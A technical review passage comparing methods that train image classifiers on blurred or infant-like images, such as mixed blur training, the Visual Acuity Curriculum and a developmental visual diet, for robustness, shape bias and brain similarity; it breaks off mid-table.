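Networks may need blur in fewer than half of their training images. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), networks trained without blur correctly classified about 20% of test images blurred at σ = 2. When 10 to 20% of the training images had the same blur, accuracy rose above 80%. Larger shares of blurred images lowered accuracy on sharp ones, especially at stronger blur levels.

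The mixed network did less well on other tests. Yoshihara and colleagues made band-pass images by subtracting a more blurred copy of a picture from a less blurred one, which leaves only a limited range of frequencies. Mixed training widened the range the network could use, but barely helped at high frequencies, where people still did well. In another test, they divided pictures into square tiles and turned alternate tiles grey. This hides local detail but preserves the overall arrangement, and it had reduced human accuracy only slightly in earlier research. Mixed training did no better here than training on sharp images, which suggests that the network still depended on local features.

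Shape bias showed a similar pattern, rising most in the network that saw only blurred images, less in the mixed network and least under the blur-to-sharp schedule. None of these networks came near the shape bias of humans or of a network trained on painted textures. The blur-only network's gain also came with a marked loss of accuracy on such painted images.

Yoshihara and colleagues then tried to find out why blur had achieved so little. Varying σ randomly between 0 and 4 made no significant difference. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 gave broadly the same results as AlexNet, although their tolerance was more closely tied to the blur level used in training. Replacing AlexNet's first layer with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process visual input, didn't help either. With 1,000 categories instead of 16, mixed training hardly affected shape bias, but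 those networks could barely classify the cue-conflict images, so their shape bias means little.

Their doubts about mixed training concern the use of overall shape. They report no tests with pixel noise, weather effects or compression, so it is unclear whether mixed training protects against common corruptions.

### Does the network learn one solution or two?

A network trained on both sharp and blurred images could contain two separate groups of units, one for each kind of image, that share only the final decision. Yoshihara and colleagues tested this by showing each network a sharp and a blurred copy of the same picture and correlating its units' responses to the two. In the first layer, the correlation was 0.76 for the sharp-trained network and 0.84 for the mixed one. It then fell from layer to layer in the sharp-trained network but remained high in the mixed network, which is consistent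 with the mixed network processing both copies in the same way.

Part of this similarity comes from first-layer filters that respond to lower frequencies, where the sharp and blurred copies differ less. But when Yoshihara and colleagues fixed the first-layer filters, the correlation still rose in later layers. The network can evidently learn to extract what the copies have in common even if its first layer cannot adapt. Vasiljevic and colleagues likewise found that their retrained VGG-16 responded differently to sharp and blurred copies in its early layers but similarly in its last ones.

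If the shared features were fully general, a network that had seen other objects both sharp and blurred should recognise blurred trucks after seeing only sharp ones. Yoshihara and colleagues withheld the blurred images of one category from training and found 19% accuracy on them, compared with 78% for the other categories and 6% for guessing. When they withheld the blurred images of eight categories, accuracy on those fell to 5%. One likely reason is that every blurred image in training belonged to one of the other eight categories, so the network learned to use blur itself as a clue to the category. The experiment may therefore underestimate how general the features are, though 19% is still a weak result.

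The common processing of sharp and blurred images extends only weakly to high-pass images, which keep only fine detail. A sharp image contains all the low frequencies of its blurred copy, so the network can use those for both, but a high-pass image has almost nothing in common with a blurred one. In people, higher visual areas nevertheless respond similarly to high-pass and blurred pictures of the same kind of object. In the mixed network, the average correlation between responses to such pictures never exceeded 0.3, even in the final output, and blur training did not make the responses more similar.

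### Mixtures based on everyday vision

After finding that their networks trained on blurred and then sharp images lost the ability to recognize blurred objects, Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, kept blurred images in the training set throughout. They trained eight CNNs, from AlexNet to ResNet-101, on the 1,000 ImageNet categories for 70 epochs. They trained one version of each network on sharp images only, one with weak blur and one with strong blur.

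The weak mixture imitates defocus. Jang and Tong estimated how blurred an object is just before a person looks at it, using recordings of people's eye movements and surroundings during everyday tasks such as walking or making a sandwich. Most of these objects are nearly sharp. The strong mixture imitates the loss of resolution away from the centre of gaze, and its five blur levels occur equally often. The table compares both with the half-and-half mixture of Yoshihara and colleagues. All images were 224 pixels wide, so the values of σ are directly comparable.

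| Blur (σ in pixels) | Half-and-half | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sharp) | 50% | 69.4% | 20% |
| 1 | – | 21.3% | 20% |
| 2 | – | 6.5% | 20% |
| 3 | – | 2.0% | – |
| 4 | 50% | 0.6% | 20% |
| 5 | – | 0.2% | – |
| 8 | – | – | 20% |

Jang and Tong tested the networks on the 15 standard corruptions of ImageNet-C and four additional ones: Gaussian blur, speckle noise, spatter and altered colour saturation. Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of the 19. Weak blur gave small gains throughout. Strong blur gave much larger gains on all five types of blur and all four types of pixel noise, and also helped with elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. It did not help with snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, saturation or spatter. Strong blur therefore clearly helped with only twelve corruptions, so the other two significant gains were presumably slight or came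 from weak blur.

Five of the twelve distortions are forms of blur. The improvement on noise is more impressive because noise adds fine detail, whereas blur removes it. Jang and Tong present the improvement on noise as evidence against the claim that training on one distortion does not protect against others.

Jang and Tong's results conflict with those of Geirhos and colleagues, who found that none of their single-distortion networks, including the one trained on blur, did much better than chance on a type of noise it had not seen. But the tests differed. Geirhos and colleagues compared their networks at one intermediate noise level, while ImageNet-C has five severities, which makes a modest gain easier to detect. They also reduced image contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, and strong blur did not solve the problem of low contrast. Their training set was only about a fifth the size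 of ImageNet. Finally, Jang and Tong asked whether blur training beats ordinary training, whereas Geirhos and colleagues looked for accuracy near that of people or of a specialised network. Blur training can improve considerably on ordinary training and still fall far short of that accuracy.

Jang and Tong found that training on both blurred and sharp images increased overall robustness and shape bias in three vision transformers, as it had in CNNs. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and compute relations between them. In another experiment, with AlexNet, they mixed sharp images with images that were sharp in the centre and increasingly blurred towards the edge. This also made the network more robust, even though the test images did not have this added blur. The result is exploratory and comes from one architecture, but it suggests that the blur need not cover the whole image.

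### Why the shape results differ

With strong blur, Jang and Tong's networks reached a shape bias of more than 60%, well below the human level of about 96%. Weak blur produced only a small increase, although the increase appeared in all 16 object categories. Jang and Tong compare this result with that of Yoshihara and colleagues, whose blur they describe as moderate.

The strength of the blur probably matters, but this comparison is misleading. Images with σ = 4 or more made up less than 1% of the weak mixture, 40% of the strong mixture and 50% of the half-and-half mixture. If exposure to heavy blur were all that mattered, Yoshihara and colleagues should have found a large effect with the half-and-half mixture.

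The strong mixture differs in two other ways. It includes σ = 8, which halves the amplitude at only about five cycles across the image and leaves little besides an object's general form. It also contains fewer sharp images, 20% instead of 50%, so features that require fine detail are less useful during training. Shape bias rose most in Yoshihara and colleagues' blur-only network, which fits the second explanation. Jang and Tong also trained on grey images, which removes colour as a cue, while Yoshihara and colleagues used colour images.

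Architecture is a less likely explanation, because both groups tested AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The number of categories does not explain the difference in any simple way either, since Yoshihara and colleagues found an even smaller effect with 1,000 categories than with 16. Training the same network on both mixtures, with the same colour treatment, would show how much of the difference comes from the blur.

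A higher shape bias is also compatible with the poor results on pictures with greyed-out tiles. Jang and Tong traced VGG-19's decisions to the pixels that contributed most. The ordinary network relied on scattered patches of texture, while the strong-blur network relied on coherent parts such as a bottle's cap or a dog's head. These parts are local shapes, and a network can rely on them more than on texture without representing how the parts of an object fit together.

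Blur can even raise shape bias without any training. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred only the test images. They used OpenCLIP, a large network that had learned from captioned images, and its shape bias rose from 0.60 with every increase in blur. They also measured error consistency, which shows whether a network and a person fail on the same images:

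κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two viewers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong, and their expected agreement is how often this would happen if their errors were independent. If a person gets 80% of images right and a network gets 60%, they would agree on 56% by chance (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). If they actually agree on 70%, κ is (0.70 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or about 0.32.

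Blurring the test images with σ = 2.5 raised OpenCLIP's error consistency from 0.28 to 0.37, the highest value reported for this benchmark at the time. Jang and Tong had found that blur training improved agreement with people on the same benchmark, but Wolff and colleagues note that the error consistency values stayed well below 0.2. The networks differ too much in size and training data for a fair comparison of the two methods. Still, the OpenCLIP result shows that a network can behave more like people just because it receives less fine detail. A higher shape bias after blur training therefore does not prove that the network has learned a new way of recognising objects. Mixed training does have the practical advantage that the network can still use fine detail when it is present, while a blur filter at the input removes it from every image.

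### Comparisons with the brain

Jang and Tong mainly wanted a better model of biological vision. They used the kind of similarity analysis that Dineen and colleagues used with infants to compare the networks with brain scans of ten people who had looked at clear, low-pass and high-pass pictures. With all pictures pooled, the blur-trained networks matched the brain better in both early and higher visual areas.

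When Jang and Tong analysed the types of picture separately, the advantage of blur training appeared in early visual areas for clear and high-pass pictures, but not for low-pass ones. The high-pass advantage arose because early visual areas responded similarly to different high-pass pictures, whereas ordinary networks easily told them apart. Blur training made the networks worse at distinguishing these pictures and therefore more similar to the brain, so better agreement with the brain does not always mean better recognition.

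Training with strong blur also improved predictions of single-neuron recordings from monkeys in V1 and the next visual area, V2. The average gain was 1.4 times the spread of the gains across the eight networks in V1, and 1.9 times in V2. Predictions did not improve for V4 and the inferotemporal cortex, higher areas that are important for recognising objects. In another set of brain scans, from people viewing objects hidden in noise, strong blur improved the match in both early and higher areas when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, but only in early areas when the noise had the frequency content of natural images. Jang and Tong did not correct the individual tests for the large number of comparisons, so the consistent pattern in early areas is more convincing than any single result.

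In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) reused the weak and strong mixtures to train a ResNet-18 on 50 ImageNet categories. In their main experiments, they scrambled the fine detail instead of blurring it, keeping the gratings that a given blur would preserve and shifting the others to random positions. The high frequencies remained in the images but no longer carried useful information about the object. The strong mixture made the network slightly more similar to V1 and V4, but no more similar to a higher area involved in object recognition. Networks they had trained directly to match brain responses came much closer to V1 and V4.

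This effect is weaker than the one Jang and Tong found, but part of the difference comes from the method. Shao and colleagues compared brain scans from one person with only the network's last hidden layer. Jang and Tong searched all layers for the best match, which was usually an intermediate one. An early visual area such as V1 is unlikely to closely resemble a network's last hidden layer, regardless of the training images.

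The two studies also differ on adversarial perturbations. Jang and Tong found that strong blur raised average accuracy under a PGD attack with ε = 0.001 from 13.6% to 19.6%. Shao and colleagues found at most a slight benefit from scrambling everything but the low frequencies, and none when they filtered the images in the ordinary way. Their attacks ranged from ε = 1/255 to 7/255. If both groups scaled pixel values from 0 to 1, even the weakest of these attacks allowed changes about four times as large as Jang and Tong's did, so a small benefit could have disappeared under the stronger attacks.

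## Reducing blur in steps while replaying it: the Visual Acuity Curriculum

The Visual Acuity Curriculum (VAC) starts training with only blurred images, as the face experiment did, and keeps some blurred images in the training set until the end, as mixed training does. Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues, who describe VAC in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, argue that a network needs both. They expect the blurred start to teach it coarse structure before it sees any fine detail, and the later blurred images to stop it from forgetting that structure.

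### The schedule

The first 20% of the epochs are a deficit period with no sharp images. The blur's σ starts at a chosen maximum and halves with each segment until it reaches 1. Each segment lasts twice as long as the one before, loosely imitating how infant acuity improves more slowly over time. The final segment takes up the other 80% of the epochs and introduces sharp images.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten categories. Training lasts 200 epochs. The maximum blur, σ = 2, halves the amplitude of patterns with three cycles across the image. The deficit period lasts 40 epochs, split 1:2 into 13 epochs at σ = 2 and 27 at σ = 1. The remaining 160 epochs are nominally sharp.

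They are only nominally sharp because of the replay. For every image, the training program draws a blur level at random from those introduced so far. If n_j is the number of epochs in segment j, the probability of that segment's blur level during segment k is

p_j = n_j / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_k).

In the last segment, σ = 2 therefore has a probability of 13/200 and σ = 1 a probability of 27/200, so a fifth of the images are still blurred.

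| Epochs | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | Sharp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | 100% | – | – |
| 14–40 | 32.5% | 67.5% | – |
| 41–200 | 6.5% | 13.5% | 80% |
| Whole run | 16% | 20% | 64% |

Over the whole run, 36% of the images are blurred. In general, if the deficit period lasts for a fraction d of the epochs, the fraction of images blurred is d + (1 − d)d.

Raj and colleagues also used ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories and images 224 pixels wide. They trained for 1, 3, 5 and 11 epochs at σ = 8, 4, 2 and 1, and then for 80 nominally sharp epochs. In those last 80 epochs, 1% of the images have the strongest blur and 11% have the weakest. This mix is closer to Jang and Tong's weak mixture than to their strong one. The method adds about 1% to the training time.

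### Gains on corrupted images, losses on clean ones

Raj and colleagues tested the networks on versions of both datasets corrupted with ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types at five severities. Their mCE is the plain average error. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows what share of images would have to be corrupted, in the benchmark's mix of types and severities, before VAC makes fewer errors overall than ordinary training.

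| Network | Clean error, ordinary → VAC | mCE, ordinary → VAC | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CIFAR-10* | | | |
| All-Conv | 6.13 → 6.77 | 31.19 → 27.83 | 16% |
| ResNet-18 | 5.24 → 6.92 | 25.03 → 18.78 | 21% |
| ResNet-56 | 6.55 → 10.37 | 28.67 → 20.37 | 32% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 14.66 → 16.90 | 33.03 → 29.60 | 40% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.07 → 7.66 | 17.00 → 16.39 | 49% |
| *ImageNet-100* | | | |
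| ResNet-18 | 13.12 → 15.24 | 53.66 → 49.23 | 32% |
| ResNet-50 | 10.96 → 15.98 | 51.86 → 49.03 | 64% |

VAC lowered every network's error on corrupted images but raised its error on clean ones. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reduces overall error if corrupted images are at all common. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, error fell by 2.83 points on corrupted images and rose by 5.02 points on clean ones, so VAC reduces overall error only if at least nearly two-thirds of the images are corrupted. Raj and colleagues call the loss of clean accuracy marginal, but that word hardly fits an error rate that rises by almost half.

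The gain was smallest for ConvNeXt, the most modern CNN of the group, which already had the lowest corruption error without blur. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages of three runs, but each ImageNet-100 figure comes from a single run, so small differences there are weak evidence.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the improvement covered most corruption types, including Gaussian and impulse noise, snow, frost, defocus and frosted glass. Raj and colleagues stress that the network never saw any of these in training. This is a fair point for noise and frost, but less so for defocus, because the curriculum trains on blurred images.

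Performance got worse on images with altered brightness or contrast. Raj and colleagues suspect that the curriculum removes sparse details that a network needs in dark images. Jang and Tong's strong mixture, which had no blurred start, did not help with brightness or contrast either, so the weakness probably comes from blur itself rather than the schedule.

### Does the order matter?

Raj and colleagues attribute the robustness to the early deficit, not just to training on blurred images. To support this, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several other schedules.

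| Training | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.43 | 24.60 |
| VAC (13 epochs at σ = 2, 27 at σ = 1, 160 sharp) | 6.63 | 17.58 |
| Equal steps (20 at σ = 2, 20 at σ = 1, 160 sharp) | 7.07 | 17.99 |
| Random 20% of images at σ = 2 throughout | 6.18 | 18.02 |
| σ = 2 throughout, in a gradually falling share of images | 6.33 | 20.28 |
| 20 epochs at σ = 2, then 180 sharp, no replay | 20.21 | 23.52 |
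| Reversed (13 sharp, 27 at σ = 1, 160 at σ = 2) | 14.95 | 35.98 |
| All images at σ = 2 throughout | 67.67 | 68.16 |

The reversed schedule did far worse than VAC, but it reverses only the blur levels, not the time spent on each. It spends 160 epochs at σ = 2, compared with 13 in VAC. Even if it followed the same replay rule, 64% of its images would have had the strongest blur, compared with 16% under VAC. A proper reversal would have started with 160 sharp epochs and ended with 13 at σ = 2. The result mainly confirms that too much blur is harmful, which the last row of the table also shows.

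Raj and colleagues attribute the abrupt switch's poor result to forgetting, since the network never saw a blurred image again after epoch 20. Forgetting would explain errors on blurred images, but not why the network got 20% of sharp images wrong after training only on sharp images for 180 epochs. Its error was also just 3.3 points higher on corrupted images than on clean ones, compared with 19.2 points for ordinary training, which suggests the network never learned to use fine detail. That would fit the idea of a critical learning period, which Raj and colleagues set out to qualify. The experiment removed both the replay and the intermediate step at σ = 1, so it cannot show which of the two mattered.

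The most informative comparison is with the network that saw a random 20% of its images blurred throughout training. It had no deficit period and its blur followed no order, yet its corruption error was 18.02, only 0.44 points higher than VAC's. It achieved about 94% of VAC's improvement over ordinary training, and its clean error was 0.45 points lower than VAC's.

A difference of 0.44 is too small to support the claim about order. In the main comparison, the same network trained with VAC on the same dataset scored 18.78, 1.20 points worse than here and worse than the constant mixture. Even the score for ordinary training differs by 0.43 between the two comparisons. Raj and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between runs.

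The two networks also saw different amounts of blur. Both had σ = 2 in about a fifth or a sixth of their images, but VAC added σ = 1 in another fifth. This extra blur could explain a small advantage even if the order had no effect. Results for different lengths of the deficit period also suggest that the amount of blur matters. As the period grew from 5% to 40% of training, the blurred share of all images rose from about 10% to 64%, corruption error fell from 19% to 17.3%, and clean error rose to 9.02%. Most of the improvement in corruption error was already present with the shortest period, when only about a tenth of the images were blurred.

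A decisive test of whether the order matters would train on VAC's mix of images (64% sharp, 20% blurred at σ = 1 and 16% at σ = 2) in random order. Katzhendler and Weinshall made this kind of comparison for faces, and random order did better.

Independent work gives some support to replay itself. *CBM* (Jarcă, Croitoru and Ionescu, 2024) made images harder by masking more patches as training went on. The schedule that usually worked best returned to unmasked images every five epochs and started again. For a transformer on CIFAR-100, a set like CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories, this gave 81.14% accuracy, compared with 78.94% for a single steady increase and 77.37% for constant masking. However, these accuracies are on clean images, and constant masking applied the maximum to every image, so here too the amount of masking changed along with the order.

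### Combining VAC with other augmentations

Data augmentation alters training images at random to make a network less dependent on accidental features. Raj and colleagues added VAC to five common methods by blurring each image before applying the augmentation. MixUp blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. RandAugment picks operations at random, while AutoAugment uses combinations that a search procedure found to work well. Adversarial training adds images perturbed to fool the network. All results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

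| Augmentation | Clean error, alone → with VAC | mCE, alone → with VAC |
|---|---|---|
| MixUp | 4.40 → 5.68 | 19.00 → 18.66 |
| CutMix | 4.14 → 4.87 | 28.90 → 21.99 |
| Adversarial training | 6.24 → 9.01 | 16.29 → 15.82 |
| RandAugment | 4.97 → 6.08 | 18.77 → 14.59 |
| AutoAugment | 4.78 → 6.07 | 18.21 → 15.04 |

Used alone, MixUp, RandAugment and AutoAugment each gave about as much robustness as VAC, and they lowered clean error, whereas VAC raised it. Someone who can use only one method therefore has little reason to choose VAC. But adding VAC to RandAugment or AutoAugment reduced corruption error by another three to four points, so blur must protect against some damage that those two do not. With MixUp and adversarial training, the extra gain was under half a point, which is hardly worth the loss of accuracy on clean images.

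None of these experiments combined an augmentation with a constant 20% share of blurred images. That mixture did well by itself, so the combination might have produced the same gains more simply.

### Blurring the network's features instead of its images

An earlier method leaves the images sharp and blurs what the network computes from them. Sinha, Garg and Larochelle (2020), in *Curriculum by Smoothing*, placed a Gaussian filter after every convolutional layer, so that a layer with weights w turns its input x into

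h = ReLU(pool(G_σ ∗ (w ∗ x))).

Here ∗ is convolution, G_σ is the blur, pooling shrinks the result and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The weights are random at the start of training and fill the feature maps with noise, which the blur suppresses. For small datasets, σ starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% every five epochs, until the network is practically ordinary.

The aim was higher accuracy on ordinary images. ResNet-18 improved from 87.1% to 90.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.9% to 71.0% on ImageNet. Keeping σ at 1 throughout lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 85.3%, and blurring only the images lowered it to 80.0%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the filters should act on the features, not the images.

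That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the mathematics. The order of two convolutions does not matter, so G_σ ∗ (w ∗ x) equals w ∗ (G_σ ∗ x). Blurring the first layer's output is therefore the same as blurring the image, except near the edges. Yet in a small three-layer network, filtering only the first layer's output raised accuracy from 57.0% to 60.0%. The two experiments used different networks, but an almost identical operation should not help so clearly in one and do so much harm in the other.

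When Jarcă and colleagues re-tested Curriculum by Smoothing on three architectures and four datasets, with five runs each, it improved accuracy in only two of the twelve combinations. Both were with ResNet-18, which gained 0.33 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.13 on CIFAR-100. On 200 ImageNet categories, ResNet-18 lost 1.9 points and the larger Wide-ResNet-50 lost 7.7. The largest loss, 15.5 points, was for a transformer on CIFAR-100. The transformer had already been trained on another dataset, so smoothing its features probably destroyed useful information.

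Feature smoothing did not make networks robust to corruptions either. When Raj and colleagues applied it to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, corruption error rose from 24.60 to 27.87, although it protected better than VAC against an adversarial attack. FixRes, which trains at low resolution and then fine-tunes at a higher one, also did worse than ordinary training, with a corruption error of 27.21. Both methods end training with ordinary sharp processing and no replay.

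### Low frequencies first in transformers

Other researchers have started with coarse images to save computing time. In *EfficientTrain*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2022) first tested how much fine detail a network needs early in training. They trained DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, on ImageNet for 300 epochs and removed all frequencies above 60 cycles per image for the first 225. Final accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 80.3% for ordinary training.

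The abrupt switch in the VAC experiments also had no replay and failed badly, but the blur there was much more restrictive than this filter. An image 224 pixels wide can contain up to 112 cycles, so the filter left more than half of the range intact and the transformer lost texture. On a CIFAR-10 image, σ = 2 halves the amplitude at just three cycles, which removes most of the object.

Wang and colleagues also found that networks learn coarse information first even without a curriculum. They took a network trained on ordinary images and chose two filters, one passing low frequencies and one passing high frequencies, so that the finished network scored 71.3% with either. After 20 epochs, the same network had scored 46.9% on the low frequencies and 23.9% on the high ones. Ordinary training thus already follows something like the infant sequence. This may be why withholding fine detail early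 does little harm, and also why it adds so little when the network will be trained on the same mixture anyway.

EfficientTrain uses this to speed up training. It keeps only the low frequencies of the image's spectrum and converts them back into a smaller picture, which takes less computation to process. This reduces training time by a factor of more than 1.5 without loss of accuracy. In the re-test by Jarcă and colleagues, EfficientTrain improved accuracy in ten of twelve combinations. Its successor, *EfficientTrain++* (2024), reports that simply shrinking the images works less well, because shrinking lets some high frequencies through.

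In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) shrank the images anyway because shrinking is simple. They also measured robustness, which the EfficientTrain work did not. DINOv2 trains vision transformers without labels. One copy of the network learns to match another copy's response to a different crop of the same picture, and a simple linear classifier then uses the finished features. For the first 75% of the epochs, Zhang and colleagues halved the width and height of the crops, leaving at most 56 cycles across the larger ones. They then switched to full resolution without replaying the small images. In their complete method, this second stage also covers a random square of each image with Gaussian noise.

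The table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories. The ordinary network trained for 250 epochs and the others for 200, which gave all three about the same accuracy on clean images.

| Test images | Ordinary DINOv2 | Low resolution first | Low resolution first, then noise squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.6% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Contrast | 51.5% | 55.2% | 56.1% |
| Fog | 47.1% | 48.2% | 47.9% |
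| Frost | 43.8% | 45.5% | 47.5% |
| Defocus blur | 42.0% | 40.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 44.4% | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 32.1% | 29.6% | 57.5% |
| Impulse noise | 27.0% | 25.6% | 54.6% |
| Average of 19 corruptions | 46.8% | 46.6% | 52.9% |

Starting at low resolution did not change average robustness. The network got better at handling low contrast and worse at handling noise and blur, which is nearly the opposite of VAC's pattern. Zhang and colleagues infer that it had come to depend more on high frequencies, because those were the new information in the last stage. The method also differs from VAC in architecture, training objective and strength of filtering, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of replay. The difference in results is, however, consistent with the forgetting in the earlier experiments with objects.

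Most of the complete method's gain came from the noise squares. Accuracy rose by 21 to 28 points on the four types of pixel noise, but by an average of only 1.1 points on the other 15 corruptions. Since the network was trained on Gaussian noise, the gain is largely robustness to a familiar corruption. With a larger transformer on the full ImageNet, the method did not improve average robustness. Corruption error was 56.7%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary DINOv2, and clean accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.2%. Training took 10.3 days instead of 16.6.

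## Turning infant limits on acuity and contrast into training images

Apart from the painted-texture and noise experiments, the training schedules described so far limited little besides fine detail. The developmental visual diet (DVD) of Lu and colleagues also imitates infants' poor contrast sensitivity and weak colour vision. DVD alters each training image before the network receives it, so it works with any architecture. It does not alter test images.

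Lu and colleagues collected measurements of acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity from birth to age 25 and fitted a smooth curve to each. Each training epoch corresponds to an age, and the program reads the three values for that age from the curves. Acuity sets the strength of a Gaussian blur, contrast sensitivity sets a threshold below which faint patterns disappear, and colour sensitivity sets how much the program blends the image with a grey copy.

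The number of months that pass per epoch, α, differs between versions of the method. In the balanced version, DVD-B, α is 2, so the first year of life takes six epochs and all 25 years take 150. Lu and colleagues write that training spans 25 years of development, but also that every network trained for 300 epochs. The second half of DVD-B's training probably used adult-level images, which would explain the difference. In *Getting into Shape*, an earlier abstract, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) give 150 epochs as an example at the same pace.

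### From an eye chart to a blur

A person with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what a typical adult sees from 600 feet. A typical adult, with 20/20 vision, resolves about 30 cycles per degree of visual angle. Lu and colleagues assume an object that spans 15 degrees at a distance of 60 cm, which makes it about 16 cm wide. A 20/20 viewer can resolve 450 cycles across it, and a 20/600 viewer only 15.

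To convert acuity into blur, they started from the face experiment of Vogelsang and colleagues, where σ = 4 on an image 100 pixels wide stood for 20/600 vision. The blur has to grow in proportion to the width of the image and shrink in proportion to acuity, which gives

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100 × x).

Here w is the image width in pixels and x is the acuity as a decimal, so 20/40 becomes 0.5. For w = 224, the formula reduces to σ ≈ 0.3/x.

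| Acuity | σ at w = 224 | Finest pattern the viewer can resolve | Blur halves the amplitude at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20/600 | 9.0 | 15 cycles across the image | 5 cycles |
| 20/400 | 6.0 | 22 cycles | 7 cycles |
| 20/200 | 3.0 | 45 cycles | 14 cycles |
| 20/100 | 1.5 | 90 cycles | 28 cycles |
| 20/40 | 0.6 | 225 cycles | 70 cycles |
| 20/20 | 0.3 | 450 cycles | 140 cycles |

An image of this width contains at most 112 cycles, so a blur of 0.3 has very little effect. At the limit of acuity, the blur correctly leaves less than 0.1% of the amplitude, but it also leaves only 17% at half that frequency, which the viewer can still resolve. The acuity step therefore already imitates some loss of contrast sensitivity.

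The assumed viewing angle matters as much as the infant data. Avberšek and colleagues assumed that a picture spans 60 degrees instead of 15. At 60 degrees, a 20/600 viewer would resolve 60 cycles across the picture, and the matching σ would be 2.2 instead of 9.0.

Newborn acuity is uncertain too. Horwood, writing for the American Academy of Ophthalmology, puts it at no better than 20/600, rising to 20/200 at one year. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Infant Perception* gives 20/200 to 20/400 at birth. Depending on the estimate, σ for the first training images could be anywhere from 3 to 9.

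This threefold range makes little difference to DVD-B, because the first year takes up only six epochs. σ falls to 3 by the end of that year using Horwood's figures, or to 1.5 after three epochs using Maurer's figure of 20/100 at six months. Either way, DVD-B blurs its images heavily for only a few epochs, whereas Jang and Tong's strong mixture included heavy blur until the end of training.

### The contrast threshold

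For the contrast limit, the program first applies a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into its gratings and gives the strength of each. It does this separately for the red, green and blue channels. It then sets every component weaker than a threshold to zero and adds the remaining ones back together, an operation called the inverse transform. The threshold is

T = Pmax × β × (1 − C) / max(⌊t/λ⌋, 1).

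- t is the simulated age in months.
- Pmax is the strength of the strongest component in any of the three colour channels, so the threshold adapts to each picture.
- C is the viewer's contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lu and colleagues use peak sensitivity, meaning sensitivity at whichever frequency the viewer sees best.
- β sets the threshold at birth as a fraction of Pmax.
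- λ is a number of months that controls an additional reduction with age. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and the maximum keeps the denominator from falling below 1.

DVD-B uses β = 0.0001 and λ = 150. At birth, t is 0 and C is close to 0, so the threshold is

T = Pmax × 0.0001 × (1 − 0) / 1 = 0.0001 Pmax.

For a second age, take four years, which DVD-B reaches at epoch 24. Lu and colleagues plot C without listing its values, but they fitted their curve in the same way as Dekker and colleagues, who found that sensitivity roughly doubles between ages 4 and 18. That suggests a C of about 0.5 at t = 48. Since 48/150 rounds down to 0, the denominator is still 1, and

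T = Pmax × 0.0001 × (1 − 0.5) / 1 = 0.00005 Pmax.

The same calculation shows that λ has almost no effect in DVD-B, because the denominator stays at 1 until t reaches 300 months, and by then C is 1 and the threshold is zero.

Lu and colleagues also selected DVD-S, a version that favours shape bias, and DVD-P, which favours recognition performance. The table gives T as a fraction of Pmax, with C assumed to be about 0.95 at age 12 because Dekker and colleagues found that 90% of the late change was complete by then.

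| Version | α | β | λ | Birth | Age 4 | Age 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD-S | 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 (epoch 48) | 0.000005 (epoch 144) |
| DVD-B | 2 | 0.0001 | 150 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 (epoch 24) | 0.000005 (epoch 72) |
| DVD-P | 4 | 0.0004 | 50 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 (epoch 12) | 0.00001 (epoch 36) |

DVD-S and DVD-B have the same threshold at every age until the late teens. Almost the only difference between them is that DVD-S spends twice as many epochs at each age. DVD-P starts with a threshold four times as high as DVD-B's but passes through childhood twice as fast.

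Lu and colleagues chose these settings by searching over four values of α, four of β and three of λ, and comparing the accuracy and shape bias of the resulting networks. They used human data to set how C changes with age, but chose how strict the threshold is at birth and how long it lasts based on the networks' performance.

### Power, amplitude and mean brightness

Lu and colleagues define Pmax as the maximum spectral power but also write that the program deletes frequencies whose amplitude falls below T. Power is the square of amplitude, so a grating with 1% of the largest amplitude has 0.01% of the largest power, which is DVD-B's threshold at birth. If the program compared amplitudes instead of powers, it would keep gratings up to 100 times fainter.

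They also do not state whether Pmax includes the image's mean brightness, which the Fourier transform represents as the zero-frequency component. In an ordinary photograph, this component is by far the strongest.

Converting the threshold into contrast shows how much depends on these two points. In an image with N pixels and mean brightness m, the transform gives the mean a size of N × m. A grating that rises and falls by an amount a around the mean produces two components of size N × a/2. The power of each, relative to that of the mean, is (a/2m)². Since a/m is the contrast of the grating, the lowest contrast that survives is

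2 × √(T/Pmax),

provided that T refers to power and Pmax includes the mean. For DVD-B, this is 2% at birth, 1.4% at age 4 and 0.4% at age 12. The next table compares this reading with the others, for a newborn-stage image whose strongest grating has a contrast of 20%.

| The program compares | Pmax includes the mean | Pmax leaves out the mean |
|---|---|---|
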